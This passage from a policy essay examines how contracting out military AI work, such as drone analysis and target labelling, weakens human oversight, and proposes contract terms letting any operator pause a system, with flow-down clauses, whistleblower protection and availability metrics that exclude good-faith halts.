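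The Uruzgan airstrike fits Elish's warning even less well. The contractor's analyst had very little control over the strike, but the military's investigation mainly blamed the drone's crew and the commanders. Outsourcing can spread responsibility so widely that nobody takes much of it. The agency can say it relied on the contractor, and the contractor can say it followed the agency's instructions, which may also help it in court. Elish's warning is therefore most useful for operators the public can easily identify, such as a safety driver or the officer who approved a strike. Operators further down the chain may be more likely to lose their jobs quietly while the system continues unchanged.

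### When leaving works

Outsourcing arguably improves oversight, because a contractor's employee, unlike a sergeant, can usually resign without risking a criminal charge. A supplier can go further and refuse to sell. If the military depends on its product, officials have to listen, because the supplier is harder to replace than a sergeant. They gave themselves six months to replace Claude, for example.

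But freedom to leave helps oversight only if a departure changes what happens to the system. Suppose two of the ten analysts on a shift would challenge a false label and the other eight would confirm it. If the two resign and their replacements would also confirm it, no one on the shift is left to challenge the label. The economist Albert Hirschman described a similar problem in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). The people who care most about quality are often the first to leave, so an organisation can lose the members who would have complained most effectively.

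The drone contracts show that replacing a contractor can change very little. SAIC lost the special operations work to MacAulay-Brown in 2011, and Zel Technologies took over in 2015, with MacAulay-Brown still supplying some of the specialists. The Bureau found that analysts often moved to the new company when the contract changed hands. If SAIC had left in protest, many of the same analysts might soon have been doing the same work for its replacement.

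Resignation works better when the person is hard to replace and explains the reason to someone who can act, but it has to happen early enough. A machine learning engineer who resigns before a targeting tool enters service, and tells an inspector general why, could delay it for months. An analyst who resigns at 2 am may delay one shift only until a colleague takes over, and that colleague may never hear what was wrong.

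Suppliers have more leverage, but they don't often use it to stop things. The Bulletin studied nine AI firms with more than $5.8 billion earmarked for Pentagon work in the last fiscal year. Their spending on defence lobbying grew from about $650,000 to $7.7 million in a decade, while industry leaders pressed for faster purchases and less regulation. A company with that much revenue at stake may be able to refuse, but it also has more to lose. The threat to withdraw is most credible when rivals can't quickly supply a similar product, and by 2026 several could. An agency would therefore be unwise to rely on its suppliers for oversight.

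### Contract terms that would help

The most obvious remedy is to let only officials halt an AI system, since they answer to the public and most civil servants have some protection if they refuse an unlawful order. But the person watching the screen may be a contractor's employee, who would then have to wait for an official to stop the tool. Keeping an official at a single post around the clock takes about five people, since a week has 168 hours and each person works about 40. An agency that hired contractors because it was short of staff may struggle to find them.

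It would be better to let any operator pause the system but let only an official restart it. This should also fit more easily with the rules on inherently governmental work, because a short pause that an official can reverse commits the government to little, whereas continuing to use a tool that someone has just called dangerous is a decision about how much risk to accept. Policy Letter 11-01 requires agencies that contract out sensitive support work to set "specified ranges of acceptable decisions" in advance. A contract could therefore let an analyst pause labelling for up to 30 minutes if the tool marks a protected vehicle as a target. Air defence would need a different rule, because 30 minutes without protection could be disastrous.

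The analyst's authority to pause the system has to bind every company in the chain. A flow-down clause, which a prime contractor must repeat in its subcontracts, could give the analyst this authority regardless of who pays their wages. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) explains that the General Services Administration's draft AI clause already has separate flow-down terms for four kinds of supplier. A clause on halting could similarly require the integrator to provide a working control, the supplier to investigate the fault and the staffing company to keep the analyst in their job.

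Job protection is the hardest part to put in a contract, because the analyst isn't a party to the agreement between the companies. If the staffing company breaks its promise, the analyst may have no right to sue unless the clause grants one. The Energy Department deals with this by putting a whistleblower clause in its contracts and subcontracts and by letting employees bring their own complaints under Part 708. Other agencies would probably need Congress to create a similar right. Congress could borrow from the EU's Platform Work Directive and protect people who override the system, whether or not each override was correct.

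Analysts also need a direct line to an official at any hour. The agency could name an on-call contract representative for every shift, with power to pause the service and a duty to record the answer. The analyst's report would then also reach someone who can receive a protected disclosure. The line would work only if the official had time to answer it. A former Air Force programme manager told the Bureau that the officials overseeing thousands of contracts during the surge in Afghanistan were overwhelmed. The arrangement shouldn't turn the job into a prohibited personal services contract, because calling an official for help is different from taking daily orders from one.

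Even with all these terms, a company may discourage halts if they cost it money. Suppose the contract requires the labelling tool to be available 99% of the time. In a 30-day month that allows about seven hours of downtime, so one analyst who halts the tool for a 12-hour shift could cost the company its bonus. A fee for each vehicle processed would be worse, since every check would reduce the company's income. The agency could exclude good-faith halts from the availability figure and keep paying for the analysts' time while the tool is off.

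Companies might then disguise ordinary breakdowns as safety halts. The agency could limit this by requiring the operator to record the reason immediately and having an official review a sample. It would still pay for some unnecessary pauses, as it already does for fire drills. But a supplier that loses money whenever someone stops its system has a good reason to hire operators who won't stop it.
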